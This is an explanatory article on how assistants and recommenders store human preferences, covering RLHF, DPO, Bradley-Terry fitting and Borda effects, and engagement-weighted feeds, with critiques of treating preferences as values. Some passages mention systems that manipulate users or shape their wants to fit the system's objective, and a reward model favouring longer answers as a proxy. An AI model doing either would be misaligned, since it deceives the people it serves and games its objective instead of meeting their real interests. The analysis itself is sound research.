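# How AI learning and recommendation systems represent human values and preferences

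## What a system stores when it learns what people want

AI assistants and recommender systems both adjust their output to what people want. An assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. A recommender system selects, filters and ranks content for each user of a social network, news site, shop or streaming service. Neither can directly observe what a person cares about. Developers therefore collect evidence of it (clicks, survey answers, choices between two replies, written instructions), convert that evidence into a form that can be stored, and build the system to produce output that fits what is stored. Information missing from the stored form cannot influence the output unless another part of the system supplies it.

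### A feed and an exam

Suppose a user joins a social network to stay close to her friends. The recommender has three posts it can show her: a friend's news, an angry political post, and a tutorial. She may well write a long reply to the political post, but nobody could tell from a count of her replies whether they have anything to do with why she joined.

A second case comes from *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), a paper on aligning AI systems together with the companies, markets and governments around them. A student asks an assistant for the answers to a take-home exam. The assistant can give the answers, explain the concepts without giving the answers, or refuse. Each response can be seen as helpful. Giving the answers would get the student through the exam, explaining the concepts is meant to help with both the exam and learning the material, and refusing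 might make the student learn the material.

### Values, preferences and signals

A value is something, such as friendship or honesty, that a person considers important and uses to judge options. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life" and applies the definition to matters including well-being, privacy, control over one's feed and the diversity of the news. Values can conflict. For instance, a platform that lets everyone post whatever they like serves free expression but makes some users feel less safe.

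A preference is a ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation, meaning that it belongs to a person or group and compares two things without implying that either is good. A preference also doesn't include the reason for it. The user who prefers post A to post C may care about her friend, or she may find tutorials dull.

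Preferences are usually thought of as states of mind, while a system records behaviour. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed removing this difference by defining preferences in terms of choice. Most economists have not gone that far, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but a milder version of the idea is common in AI. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) find that both language-model training and much recommender research infer people's preferences from their choices. They also dispute that preferences can stand in for values at all.

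A signal is any recorded fact that a system treats as evidence of what someone wants. Recommenders get signals from behaviour during ordinary use (clicks, plays, comments, time spent), from surveys of a very small fraction of users, and from annotation by paid raters and by users who flag items. Stray and colleagues define engagement, the common name for the behavioural signals, as behaviour that people *think* correlates with value to the user, the platform or someone else. That assumption can be wrong. If older users read more slowly, for example, a system that counts reading time as satisfaction will overestimate their satisfaction. Recommenders still rely mostly on behaviour because platforms have many orders of magnitude more data on it than on anything else.

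A utility function turns a ranking into numbers. It assigns each option a number *u* so that

*u*(X) > *u*(Y) exactly when the person prefers X to Y.

Suppose the user ranks her friend's news first, the tutorial second and the angry post last. Then *u*(A), *u*(C) and *u*(B) could be 3, 2 and 1, or 90, 5 and 1. Any numbers in the same order represent the ranking equally well, so the gaps between them carry no information. The numbers are convenient because a computer can maximise them. Giving the gaps a meaning requires further evidence, and the usual method, which goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is to use choices between gambles. If the user is indifferent between getting post C for certain and tossing a coin for A or B, then *u*(C) is halfway between *u*(A) and *u*(B).

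Preferences fit such a function only if they are complete and transitive. Complete means that for any two options, the person either ranks one higher or counts them as equal. Transitive means that someone who prefers A to C and C to B must also prefer A to B. If a user chose A over C, C over B and then B over A, no assignment of numbers could match those choices, since *u*(A) would have to be larger than itself.

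Preference data becomes a neutral input when a developer takes it as given, without asking whether it expresses a value, a habit, pressure or a mistake. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who puts career ahead of relationships. The ranking looks the same whether it comes from ambition or from the expectations of others. The user's reply to post B becomes a neutral input when it enters a training set as "replied: yes". "Neutral" describes only how the developer handles the data, which may still influence what the user sees next.

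### From base model to assistant

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, shows how the base model Llama 3.1 405B continues the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then goes on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order about social services and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training, answers the same prompt in two sentences.

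That later training is called post-training, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect example answers and train the model to imitate them token by token. For the exam request, the example might be a reply that explains the concepts. The model learns to produce similar text, but a single example contains no information about which replies to avoid.

Comparisons supply some of that. *WildTrace* (2026) describes a preference dataset as a set of triplets, each containing a prompt, a preferred answer and a less-preferred answer. The exam request would form one triplet, with "explain" preferred to "give the answers". Developers can use these triplets in two ways.

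The older way, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses a second model, called a reward model. Developers train it on thousands of ranked comparisons to give any answer a single score. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, adds that the algorithm limits each update, because an unlimited one could destroy the model's ability to use language.

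Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. It doesn't require new answers to be generated during training. The choice of method affects how one can inspect what the system has stored. A reward model is separate from the language model, so one can give it two replies to the student and read their scores. After DPO, the comparisons are stored only as changes spread through the language model's parameters.

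Many developers now add a training stage in which a program judges the output, for example by running a test on computer code or matching an answer to a known solution. Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why* that supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and the program-checked stage teaches judgement. "Judgement" needs qualifying in the exam case, because a program can check whether an exam answer is correct but not whether the assistant should have given it. That still depends on the demonstrations, the comparisons and any written rules the developer has added.

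Human feedback also comes from fewer people than the phrase suggests. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists a narrow population of labellers among the limitations of RLHF. Some large preference datasets hardly involve human labellers at all. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the comparisons used to train OLMo 3, a recent language model, consisted of 125,000 pairs produced by a rule of thumb, 125,000 judged by another language model, GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. Such a dataset stores at best an indirect estimate of what people want.

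### From a pool of posts to a ranked feed

A recommender starts with a pool of items, which may number in the billions on a large platform. Stray and colleagues describe a simplified design that many commercial systems share. Moderation first removes items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the feed, a fast algorithm narrows the pool to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit her at that moment. A slower model then gives each candidate a relevance score. A final step often compares the top items with one another, for instance to avoid showing five posts in a row on the same topic.

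Most of the personalisation happens in the scoring. The model predicts how likely this user is to respond to this item in each of several ways, and the system adds up the predictions with a weight on each:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(reply) + … + other signals

The other signals can include a source's credibility or a playlist's diversity. Platforms use them because the probability of a response may not reflect anything of value to the user.

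This example uses invented numbers and only two signals, likes and replies. The model gives the friend's news a 0.4 chance of a like and a 0.1 chance of a reply, the angry post 0.1 and 0.3, and the tutorial 0.1 and 0.05. If a like counts for 1 and a reply for 5, the friend's news scores 0.9, the angry post 1.6 and the tutorial 0.35, so the angry post ranks first. If a reply also counts for 1, the scores become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.15, and the friend's news ranks first. The predictions are the same in both cases, but the ranking depends on a judgement about how much a reply is worth, which somebody at the company made and the user has probably never seen.

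Language-model and recommender pipelines differ in whose preferences they store. In the standard language-model pipeline, labellers or judging models make the comparisons, and every user of the assistant gets the result. A recommender makes a new prediction for each user from her own history, helped by patterns across other users. It therefore stores far more about her, though nearly all of it is about what she did.

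### From connection to revenue

Edelman and colleagues use a recommender to illustrate how a wish can change as it passes through an organisation. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics in the recommender, daily active users at the company that runs it, and quarterly revenue in financial markets.

Suppose the user of the feed reads post A, is glad for her friend, and then writes two irritated replies to post B. The engagement record stores one view and two replies. Another user, who joined to argue about politics and got what he wanted, could leave the same record. The next metric up the chain, daily active users, counts each of them once, along with someone who opened the app out of habit and closed it again. The revenue figure combines all three into one total. Each step gives the same number to situations that differ in what the first user cared about, and no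 later step can restore the difference, because nobody can work out people's reasons from a total.

A system can lose value information even when its figures are accurate at every level. A manager who sees daily active users rise cannot tell from that figure whether more people feel close to their friends. To answer that, the company would have needed structured value information from the start, meaning a record of which value was at stake (here, friendship) and how it affected the choice.

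Edelman and colleagues offer the chain as an illustration and do not measure how much is lost at each link. They also note that real institutions do not form a strict hierarchy, so the loss need not grow with every step. The last link also seems weaker than the diagram suggests. According to Stray and colleagues, better-optimised content does not translate directly into revenue in many settings; a subscription service has to keep its subscribers, and present recommender designs struggle with such long-term outcomes. Such a company has some commercial reason to find out what its users came for. The choice of stored form controls only the first link, but that is also the only point where the company deals with the user herself and could ask her what she wants.

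### Forms of storage

Developers and researchers have tried at least five forms for what they learn about people.

- Pairwise scores: a number for each answer, fitted to choices between two answers, so that "explain the concepts" might score above "give the answers".
- Engagement predictions: the probability of each behaviour, such as a 0.3 chance that the user replies to post B.
- Text: a principle in ordinary language, such as "be helpful to users".
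- Named values: a score for a person or an item on each of a list of values, such as a high score for friendship on post A.
- Recorded reasons: the consideration behind a choice, for instance that the user wants post A because it keeps her in touch with a friend.

Edelman and colleagues classify models more broadly. They call a model preferentist if it consists only of preferences or a utility function, and they count both RLHF and engagement-maximising recommenders as examples. Values-as-text covers principles in ordinary language, with no fixed account of what a value is or how values relate. A thick model of value specifies what form a value takes and how values connect, but leaves people to decide which values they hold. Recorded reasons can belong in this category if the record has that structure. Preferentist models already run feeds and train assistants, while advocates of thick models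 admit that these are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

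## Are preferences enough to stand for values?

Anyone who wants a system to store more than preferences has to show that preferences leave out something important. Philosophers and economists were arguing about whether they do long before anyone trained a language model on comparisons, and most of their arguments apply to AI systems too.

### The case for preferences

Unlike values, choices leave a record. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject the preferentist approach, but they describe its central assumption, that people act to satisfy their preferences, as wildly successful. This assumption underlies modern economics and has influenced sociology, law and cognitive science.

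Using preferences also seems to spare designers from judging what is good for people. If a recommender stores preferences, its designer does not have to decide whether friendship is better than political argument, because the system can show political arguments to users who want them. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) traces this approach to an economic tradition that uses preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare, on the grounds that people are better off the more they get what they prefer.

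The remaining attraction is mathematical. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that a utility function exists for anyone whose preferences between gambles meet four conditions. Two of these are completeness and transitivity. Continuity requires preferences to vary smoothly with the probabilities. Independence requires a preference for X over Y to survive when both options carry the same fixed chance of some third outcome. Such a person values a gamble at its expected utility,

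*U*(gamble) = *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …,

and prefers whichever gamble has the higher total.

Utility functions can represent more than selfish or material wants, because the theorem places no limit on what the outcomes are. Outcomes can include a friend's happiness, a fair election or a kept promise. A common simplification in machine learning is to score each moment separately and add up the scores. This works poorly for promises, because whether an act keeps a promise depends on what happened earlier. A utility function over whole sequences of events avoids that problem.

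### What a choice can mix together

This generality is also a weakness. A choice of career over relationships can come from ambition or from pressure, and Edelman and colleagues point out that a ranking can also reflect impulse purchases, addiction and passing fads. A company that manipulates a user into scrolling can then cite the scrolling as evidence that she wanted to scroll. Problems also arise without manipulation. Li notes that people adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, and that what they do often differs from what they say they prefer.

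Developers do allow for mistakes. The usual device, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose better options more often without always choosing the best:

P(choose *c*) ∝ exp(*β* × E[*U*(*c*)])

Here E[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of option *c*, and *β* measures how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At *β* = 0 she chooses at random, and as *β* grows she gets closer to always choosing the best option. If the friend's news is worth one unit more to her than the angry post, she picks the news about 73% of the time when *β* = 1.

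The formula treats mistakes as random deviations from a real preference, but habits are not random. If a user replies to angry posts every evening and regrets it every morning, a model fitted to her replies will infer that she strongly prefers angry posts, and more data of the same kind will only strengthen that inference.

Behaviour alone also cannot show which pattern is the mistake. Reversing the signs of both *β* and *U* leaves every probability unchanged, so a person who reliably pursues what she wants makes the same choices as one who wants the opposite and reliably acts against it. The second reading is absurd, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out such readings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. That would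 explain many errors, and it gives more weight to choices made after longer thought. It may well be a good assumption, but the designer has to add it, because it cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

### Missing reasons

Two students might both prefer an explanation to a list of exam answers, one because they want to understand the material and the other because they are afraid of getting caught. If nobody will check the exam, the first should still want the explanation, while the second may take the answers. A system that has stored only their identical rankings has no basis for predicting this difference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a "thin" concept for this reason.

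A preferentist can answer that the options were too coarse. If we split "explanation" into "explanation when somebody checks" and "explanation when nobody checks", a utility function will separate the students. This works in principle, though Edelman and colleagues object that encoding reasons this way requires an impractically large set of possible situations. Splitting the options also makes the function harder to learn. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, someone buys ten apples and then two oranges. Perhaps she likes apples more, but if nothing limits the shape of her utility function, one that assigns a value of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases fits equally well and doesn't help predict what she will buy on her next trip to the shop.

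Reasons also matter when people disagree. One group may rank free speech above content moderation because open argument helps people find the truth, while another may rank moderation higher because it puts dignity and safety first. Each can respond to the other's reasons. Without those reasons, Edelman and colleagues observe, the opposed rankings look like a difference in taste. Similarly, they note that in a record of preferences alone, a society's rejection of slavery is an arbitrary shift from one ordering to another.

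### Values that resist a common scale

Some values may not fit on one scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure country without political freedom. A person may find neither option better and still not regard them as equal, which is called a preferential gap. One sign of such a gap is that adding a small bonus to one option, such as a hundred pounds, doesn't make the person prefer it, as it would if the options were exactly equal. A utility function can't represent this gap because it assigns each option a number, so it must either rank one option higher or treat them as equal. There is some experimental support for this concern. Li reports two decision-making experiments in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

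Defenders of utility theory reply that gaps are irrational because they leave people open to exploitation. Suppose someone holds the secure life plus the bonus. She swaps it for the democratic life, which she ranks neither above nor below the secure life, with or without the bonus. She then swaps that for the secure life without the bonus. Each trade looked acceptable, yet she has lost the bonus for nothing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, drawing on work by Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, answer that she can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down. The second swap breaks this rule, so she refuses it. This seems to defeat the exploitation argument, but it requires her to remember what she gave up.

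### Shared norms and private tastes

People applaud at the end of a concert because that is how audiences in their society show appreciation. A preferentist model has to treat the applause as privately rewarding or as a means to some further benefit. Edelman and colleagues concede that such models can represent concern for others and rule-following that depends on what others do. But they argue that the explanation fits poorly, because people often ask what their role requires, or what would happen if everybody reasoned as they do. Someone might vote for these reasons, for example, and not because they enjoy voting.

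The economist Amartya Sen had raised a related objection in *Rational Fools* (1977), which contrasted sympathy with commitment. With sympathy, another person's suffering makes me feel worse, so helping her also helps me. With commitment, I act because I think the suffering is wrong, even if acting leaves me worse off. Because of commitment, a person's choices may not show what benefits her. Sen complained that economists nevertheless use one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise her view of what should be done and describe her actual behaviour (reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006).

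AI developers can make the same mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would personally enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most saying yes. Those answers are decent evidence about enjoyment but poor evidence about whether a developer should build the model, since that also depends on the law and on what the writers are owed. Sen's objection is strongest against a system that uses one ranking for every purpose, and weaker against one that keeps several rankings and labels each with the question that produced it.

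### Repairs to the preferentist model

Preferentists have long known about many of these problems and have proposed repairs. Edelman and colleagues list several of these repairs and reply that each depends on a judgement that the preferences do not supply.

One repair is to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were fully informed. This works well in some cases, such as when a user shares a rumour because she believes it. She would not want to share it if she knew it was false, and a system can reasonably act on that. But a designer has to decide which facts to include and how much reflection to assume, and different decisions may produce different preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the method a partial solution because some changes of value do not come from learning facts. Someone may take up an art form to appreciate it better, and her later self then has different values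 without being more rational. A system that serves only her current preferences risks shifting them in undesirable ways, while one that adds up her past, present and future preferences needs somebody to choose the weights.

Another repair is to discard choices made under distorting conditions, which welfare economists call ancillary conditions. Addiction is a standard example. A related proposal "launders" preferences by correcting them for known biases. Either can work where people agree about what counts as a distortion, but they agree less about whether an endless feed, a deadline or a persuasive friend is one. Discarding choices also only removes evidence. If a system ignores the replies a user wrote late at night, for example, it still needs other evidence of what the user wanted.

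The most promising repair uses preferences about preferences, and Sen proposed a version of it. *Rational Fools* argues for replacing the single ranking with a richer structure that includes metarankings, or rankings of rankings. As the blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) explains, an earlier scheme by the economist John Harsanyi gave each person two orderings but no way to choose between them when they conflicted. A metaranking settles which ordering takes priority. In the feed, a ranking by the user's replies might put the angry post first, then the friend's news, then the tutorial. A ranking by closeness to friends would put the friend's news first, and a ranking by what she learns would put the tutorial first. If she places the friendship ranking above the other two, she has decided for herself which one the system should follow.

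The reply still has some force here, because the user may have picked up her ideal of being a good friend from the same social pressure that distorts her other choices. Asking for her preferences about her metarankings would only raise the same problem for those preferences. A metaranking does show which kind of consideration she wants to count, but it still doesn't include her reasons.

### How far the rejoinder goes

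The rejoinder seems decisive against a system that learns only from behaviour. The reversed signs in the choice formula show that clicks alone cannot determine which clicks to ignore, so somebody has to decide. Asking people questions instead of watching them also requires judgement. One could ask for infinitely many comparisons, and Edelman and colleagues argue that choosing among them already involves taking a view about values. To find out whether someone values integrity, for instance, one has to know that a choice between truth-telling and kindness would be revealing.

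A preferentist can accept much of this. The rule "give more weight to what a user says about her habits than to what she clicks" is a judgement from outside the click data, but it still lets her decide what a good life is. Judging which evidence to trust is much more modest than judging that friendship matters more than politics. Critics of preferentism need outside judgements too, since anyone building a thick model of value must decide what counts as a value. The need for such judgements therefore gives neither side an advantage, but both have reason to state openly which ones they have made.

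The two sides also agree about some uses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept a single score in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost, or time against comfort. They also observe that labellers in RLHF seldom report what they personally want. A labeller who picks the less harmful of two answers is applying a standard of harmlessness, and her choice is evidence about that standard. On this view, developers could keep their comparison data and stop claiming that preferences are the target. But they would have to say which standard the comparisons were meant to measure, so they could no longer hope to build a system without judging what is good.

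Some critics make that judgement openly. The workshop paper *Position* (2026) argues that developers should not align AI with aggregated human preferences, because even coherent and locally legitimate preferences can drive societies towards dysfunction. It proposes that an assistant should, at a minimum, be accurate rather than flattering and honest rather than validating. But it defends this standard as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want to encounter. That defence is very close to an appeal to informed preferences, and it raises the same question of how much reflection to assume.

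### How common the neutral treatment is

The best available count comes from Smart, Ahmed and colleagues' *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026). They began with four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them. They sorted these by citation count, dropped those that mentioned value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a set of questions about how it treated values.

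Of the papers reviewed, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences to represent them, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 9% based values on principles. About 91% did not name a specific group of people whose values the system should follow.

These percentages describe one branch of research. All four starting papers concern learning from human feedback, so the papers that cite them are likely to use preference data. Smart and colleagues say the 87% is unsurprising because utility maximisation is built into RLHF. A sample that started from work on written principles or moral philosophy would probably look different. The sample also ends in 2024, so it leaves out nearly two years of recent work.

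The annotators' agreement varied a lot between questions. The text gives an average of around 85%, but the fifteen figures in the accompanying table average about 70%. Agreement was 85.5% on preferences against principles and 84.2% on utility maximisation, so those two findings are among the firmer ones. Agreement on whether a paper defined values was 75.1%, only modestly above the 67% or so expected if two people each answered "no" at random for 79% of papers. Agreement was only 52.8% on whether a paper's account of values was thin or thick, and 51.0% on whether it treated values as fixed or changing. The review's findings that 66% of papers had a thin account and 53% treated values as static therefore deserve little weight.

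A paper can also use preference data without claiming that preferences are values. One of the four starting papers, on the training of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, states that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly labellers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. Even with these caveats, the review is strong evidence that treating preferences as given was normal practice in this branch of the field.

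### What a representation might keep

The objections suggest that a plain ranking loses six kinds of information, two of which still need explaining. One is how strongly a person holds a preference. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that RLHF treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a surface preference. The other is whether a person endorses a change in what she wants. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with a system. If so, a developer who checks only whether users get what they ask for cannot distinguish a system that respects them from one that has shaped their wants to suit its own objective.

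| What to keep | Example of a record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| The reason | The student wants an explanation because she wants to understand the material | The system guesses wrongly when nobody will check the exam |
| The strength | The user objects to the post on moral grounds; she finds another one mildly dull | A mild taste counts as much as a moral commitment |
| The person | Who made the judgement, and whether the outcome affects her | Labellers who do not notice a form of discrimination outvote the people it harms |
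| The context | The question asked, the task and the circumstances | An answer about enjoyment passes for an answer about what a developer should build |
| Links between values | Honesty matters to her because it makes trust possible | The system has no guide when honesty and tact conflict |
| Endorsed change | Looking back, she is glad that her tastes changed | A system that manipulates its users appears to satisfy them |

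Few systems would need all six. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that any representation has to balance how much it can express against how easily a machine can learn and use it. A grocery service, for example, would lose customers if it asked for the reasons behind every purchase. The list matters more for an assistant that someone consults for years on many subjects, because the assistant will have to apply her reasons to new situations and her values may change. Endorsement is probably the hardest item to record reliably, because a person whose views a system has manipulated may say that she is happy with the result.

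## Turning pairwise choices into a single score

Developers usually train assistants on raters' choices between two answers. They convert these choices into one score per answer, which then stands in for everything the raters cared about. The conversion needs little mathematics, and an example with three answers and two groups of raters can show most of its weaknesses.

### From comparisons to scores

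Each comparison leaves a record of the prompt, the winning answer and the losing answer. To get scores from these records, developers need a rule that connects scores with choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(X beats Y) = σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)), where σ(*t*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*t*))

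For two options, this is the same as Boltzmann rationality, with the scores already multiplied by the reliability *β*. An option that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

To fit the model, the developer finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. These are the scores that minimize the sum of −log σ(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)) over all records. If 60 of 100 raters pick the exam answers over the explanation, the best-fitting difference between their scores is log(60/40), or about 0.41, because σ(0.41) is about 0.6. Fitting a separate score for every answer to every prompt is impossible, so the reward model is a neural network that learns to produce the scores, even for answers that no rater has seen.

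### From scores to behaviour

In the reinforcement-learning step, developers balance high scores against distance from the starting model. They maximise

E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] − *λ* × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to prompt *x*, and π_ref is the same probability for the starting model, or reference. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution has moved from the second. The weight *λ* sets the price of moving. (Papers often call it *β*, but it has nothing to do with a rater's reliability.)

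Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of the fact that this problem has an exact solution. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. That is true only if *r*(*x*, *y*) − *λ* log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] has the same value for every answer to the prompt. If we write that value as *λ* log *Z*(*x*), the best model is

π(*y*|*x*) = π_ref(*y*|*x*) × exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*λ*) / *Z*(*x*)

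and solving for the score gives

*r*(*x*, *y*) = *λ* log[π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)] + *λ* log *Z*(*x*).

Calculating *Z*(*x*) would require a sum over every possible answer, which is hopeless. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels:

P(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*λ* log[π(*y*₁|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₁|*x*)] − *λ* log[π(*y*₂|*x*)/π_ref(*y*₂|*x*)])

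Every term now comes from the two language models. DPO puts this probability into the same fitting procedure as before and adjusts π directly (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025, *Value Drifts*), so it needs no reward model. The score still exists implicitly, because anyone who has both language models can calculate how much higher one reply to the student scores than the other. DPO still assumes that one set of scores explains everybody's choices. In the simplified setting of *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), DPO gives exactly the same result as training with a reward model.

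### What the comparisons leave out

Comparisons do not fix a zero point for the scores. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, point out that scores of 100 and 50 fit a choice as well as scores of 50 and 0. A high score therefore doesn't mean that an answer is good. If both replies to the student were bad, one would still score higher than the other. The unit is also unclear. If a rater picks one answer 73% of the time, its score is 1 higher, whether she cares a little and chooses carefully or cares a lot and chooses carelessly. This is a problem when a developer compares or adds up different people's scores.

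Pairwise choices, like plain rankings, don't record why raters preferred one answer to another. If some raters choose an explanation only because it is longer and looks more thorough, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores.

The rater's identity is usually missing as well. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean any information that affects a judgement but never reaches the reward model. Their examples include the rater's identity, the question she was answering, and temporary irrationality.

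It also matters who is asked. *Whose Preferences?*, a set of slides from the Stanford course Machine Learning from Human Preferences, describes a hypothetical assistant that learns from the people who review papers for a conference. A senior professor with a light teaching load writes 800-word reviews, while a postdoc working 60 hours a week writes 400 words at midnight. If the developers take length as a sign of thoroughness, they will collect more data from the professor. The assistant will then work better for him, so he will use it more and supply still more data.

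### Three answers and two groups of raters

Suppose 60% of raters rank giving the student the answers first, explaining second and refusing last. The other 40% rank explaining first, refusing second and giving the answers last. Each rater always chooses according to their ranking, and the raters compare all three pairs equally often. Each cell below shows the share of raters who choose the row's response over the column's.

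| | Explanation | Answers | Refusal | Total | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | – | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| Answers | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| Refusal | 0.0 | 0.4 | – | 0.4 | 0 |

Explanation gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer answers to it. This happens because of a property of the best fit. For every answer X,

sum over rivals Y of σ(*r*(X) − *r*(Y)) = sum over rivals Y of the observed share choosing X over Y.

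An answer's predicted win rates must add up to its observed total. Raising an answer's score raises all of its predicted win rates, so the answer with the higher total must also have the higher score. The predictions for individual pairs can be wrong, as long as the errors cancel in the total. Here the fitted model predicts that explanation beats answers 58% of the time, when the true figure is 40%, and that it beats refusal 82% of the time, when the true figure is 100%.

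Ranking options by these totals is a voting rule called the Borda count. The more familiar version gives two points to each voter's first choice, one to the second and none to the last. Explanation then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points, the same number as in the table.

If "refusal" is removed, only one comparison remains, and "answers" wins it 60 to 40. The order of the two remaining options has reversed, although no rater has changed her mind. "Answers" also beats "refusal" 60 to 40, so it is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists Borda's tendency to miss such winners among the known failures that reward modelling inherits.

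Explanation wins only because refusal, which nobody ranks first, is among the options. Some developers would still be happy with that result, since explanation is everyone's first or second choice. Explanation would also lose to answers if each pair that includes refusal came up less than half as often as the pair of answers and explanation. A developer who sets these frequencies for convenience therefore also influences which option wins, probably without noticing.

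Siththaranjan and colleagues note that under the Borda count, raters may also gain by misreporting their preferences. In the exam case, suppose slightly more than a third of the majority pretend to prefer refusal to explanation. Explanation's total then falls below 1.2, and the majority gets its first choice.

The model's final behaviour depends on the starting model as well as the scores. Suppose the starting model gives the answers 50% of the time, explains 30% of the time and refuses 20% of the time. With the fitted scores and *λ* = 1, the trained model still gives the answers 52% of the time and explains 42%. With *λ* = 0.1, it explains 93% of the time. *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* therefore argues that the choice of starting model, or reference model, partly determines whose preferences count.

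The comparison with voting is limited because an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write a practically endless number of answers, many of them very similar, and these change during training. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* takes this objection from work by Jessica Dai and Eve Fleisig. Having no fixed set of answers seems to make the dependence on irrelevant options harder to control, because nobody can list the competing answers that went into an answer's total.

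### How strongly people care

The majority may hardly care which reply the student gets. For example, leaving refusal aside, each member of the 60% might value answers at 0.1 and explanation at 0, while each member of the 40% values explanation at 1 and answers at 0. The average utility is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for answers and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for explanation, which puts explanation ahead by 0.34. But if every rater picks the reply she values more, 60% of the choices go to answers, and the fitted score puts answers ahead by 0.41. The records would look the same if the majority had the strong preference instead.

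In a more serious example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but others miss information they need to work out how to pay for college.

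Their paper shows that, in general, fitting a Bradley-Terry model to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, whatever the hidden context is. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of noise, independently, to the value of every answer, and the noise is not too unusual. The method is therefore reasonable when disagreement is spread evenly across answers, but unreliable when it is concentrated on particular ones, as it is with the grant.

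Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores can put some options in the wrong order even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average utility in every pair. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data.

Numerical ratings would avoid this problem, because a standard least-squares fit to people's utilities converges to the average. But the developer would have to assume that one rater's 0.1 means the same as another's. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so undercounting strong preferences, though a fault in the grant case, may be a useful protection in other cases.

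### A spread of scores instead of one

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer. One version stores an average *μ* and a standard deviation *s*, and predicts choices by

P(X beats Y) = Φ((*μ*(X) − *μ*(Y)) / √(*s*(X)² + *s*(Y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version divides the scale into evenly spaced scores and learns a probability for each. In the exam case, a wide spread for "give the answers" would warn the developer that raters disagreed or had applied different standards.

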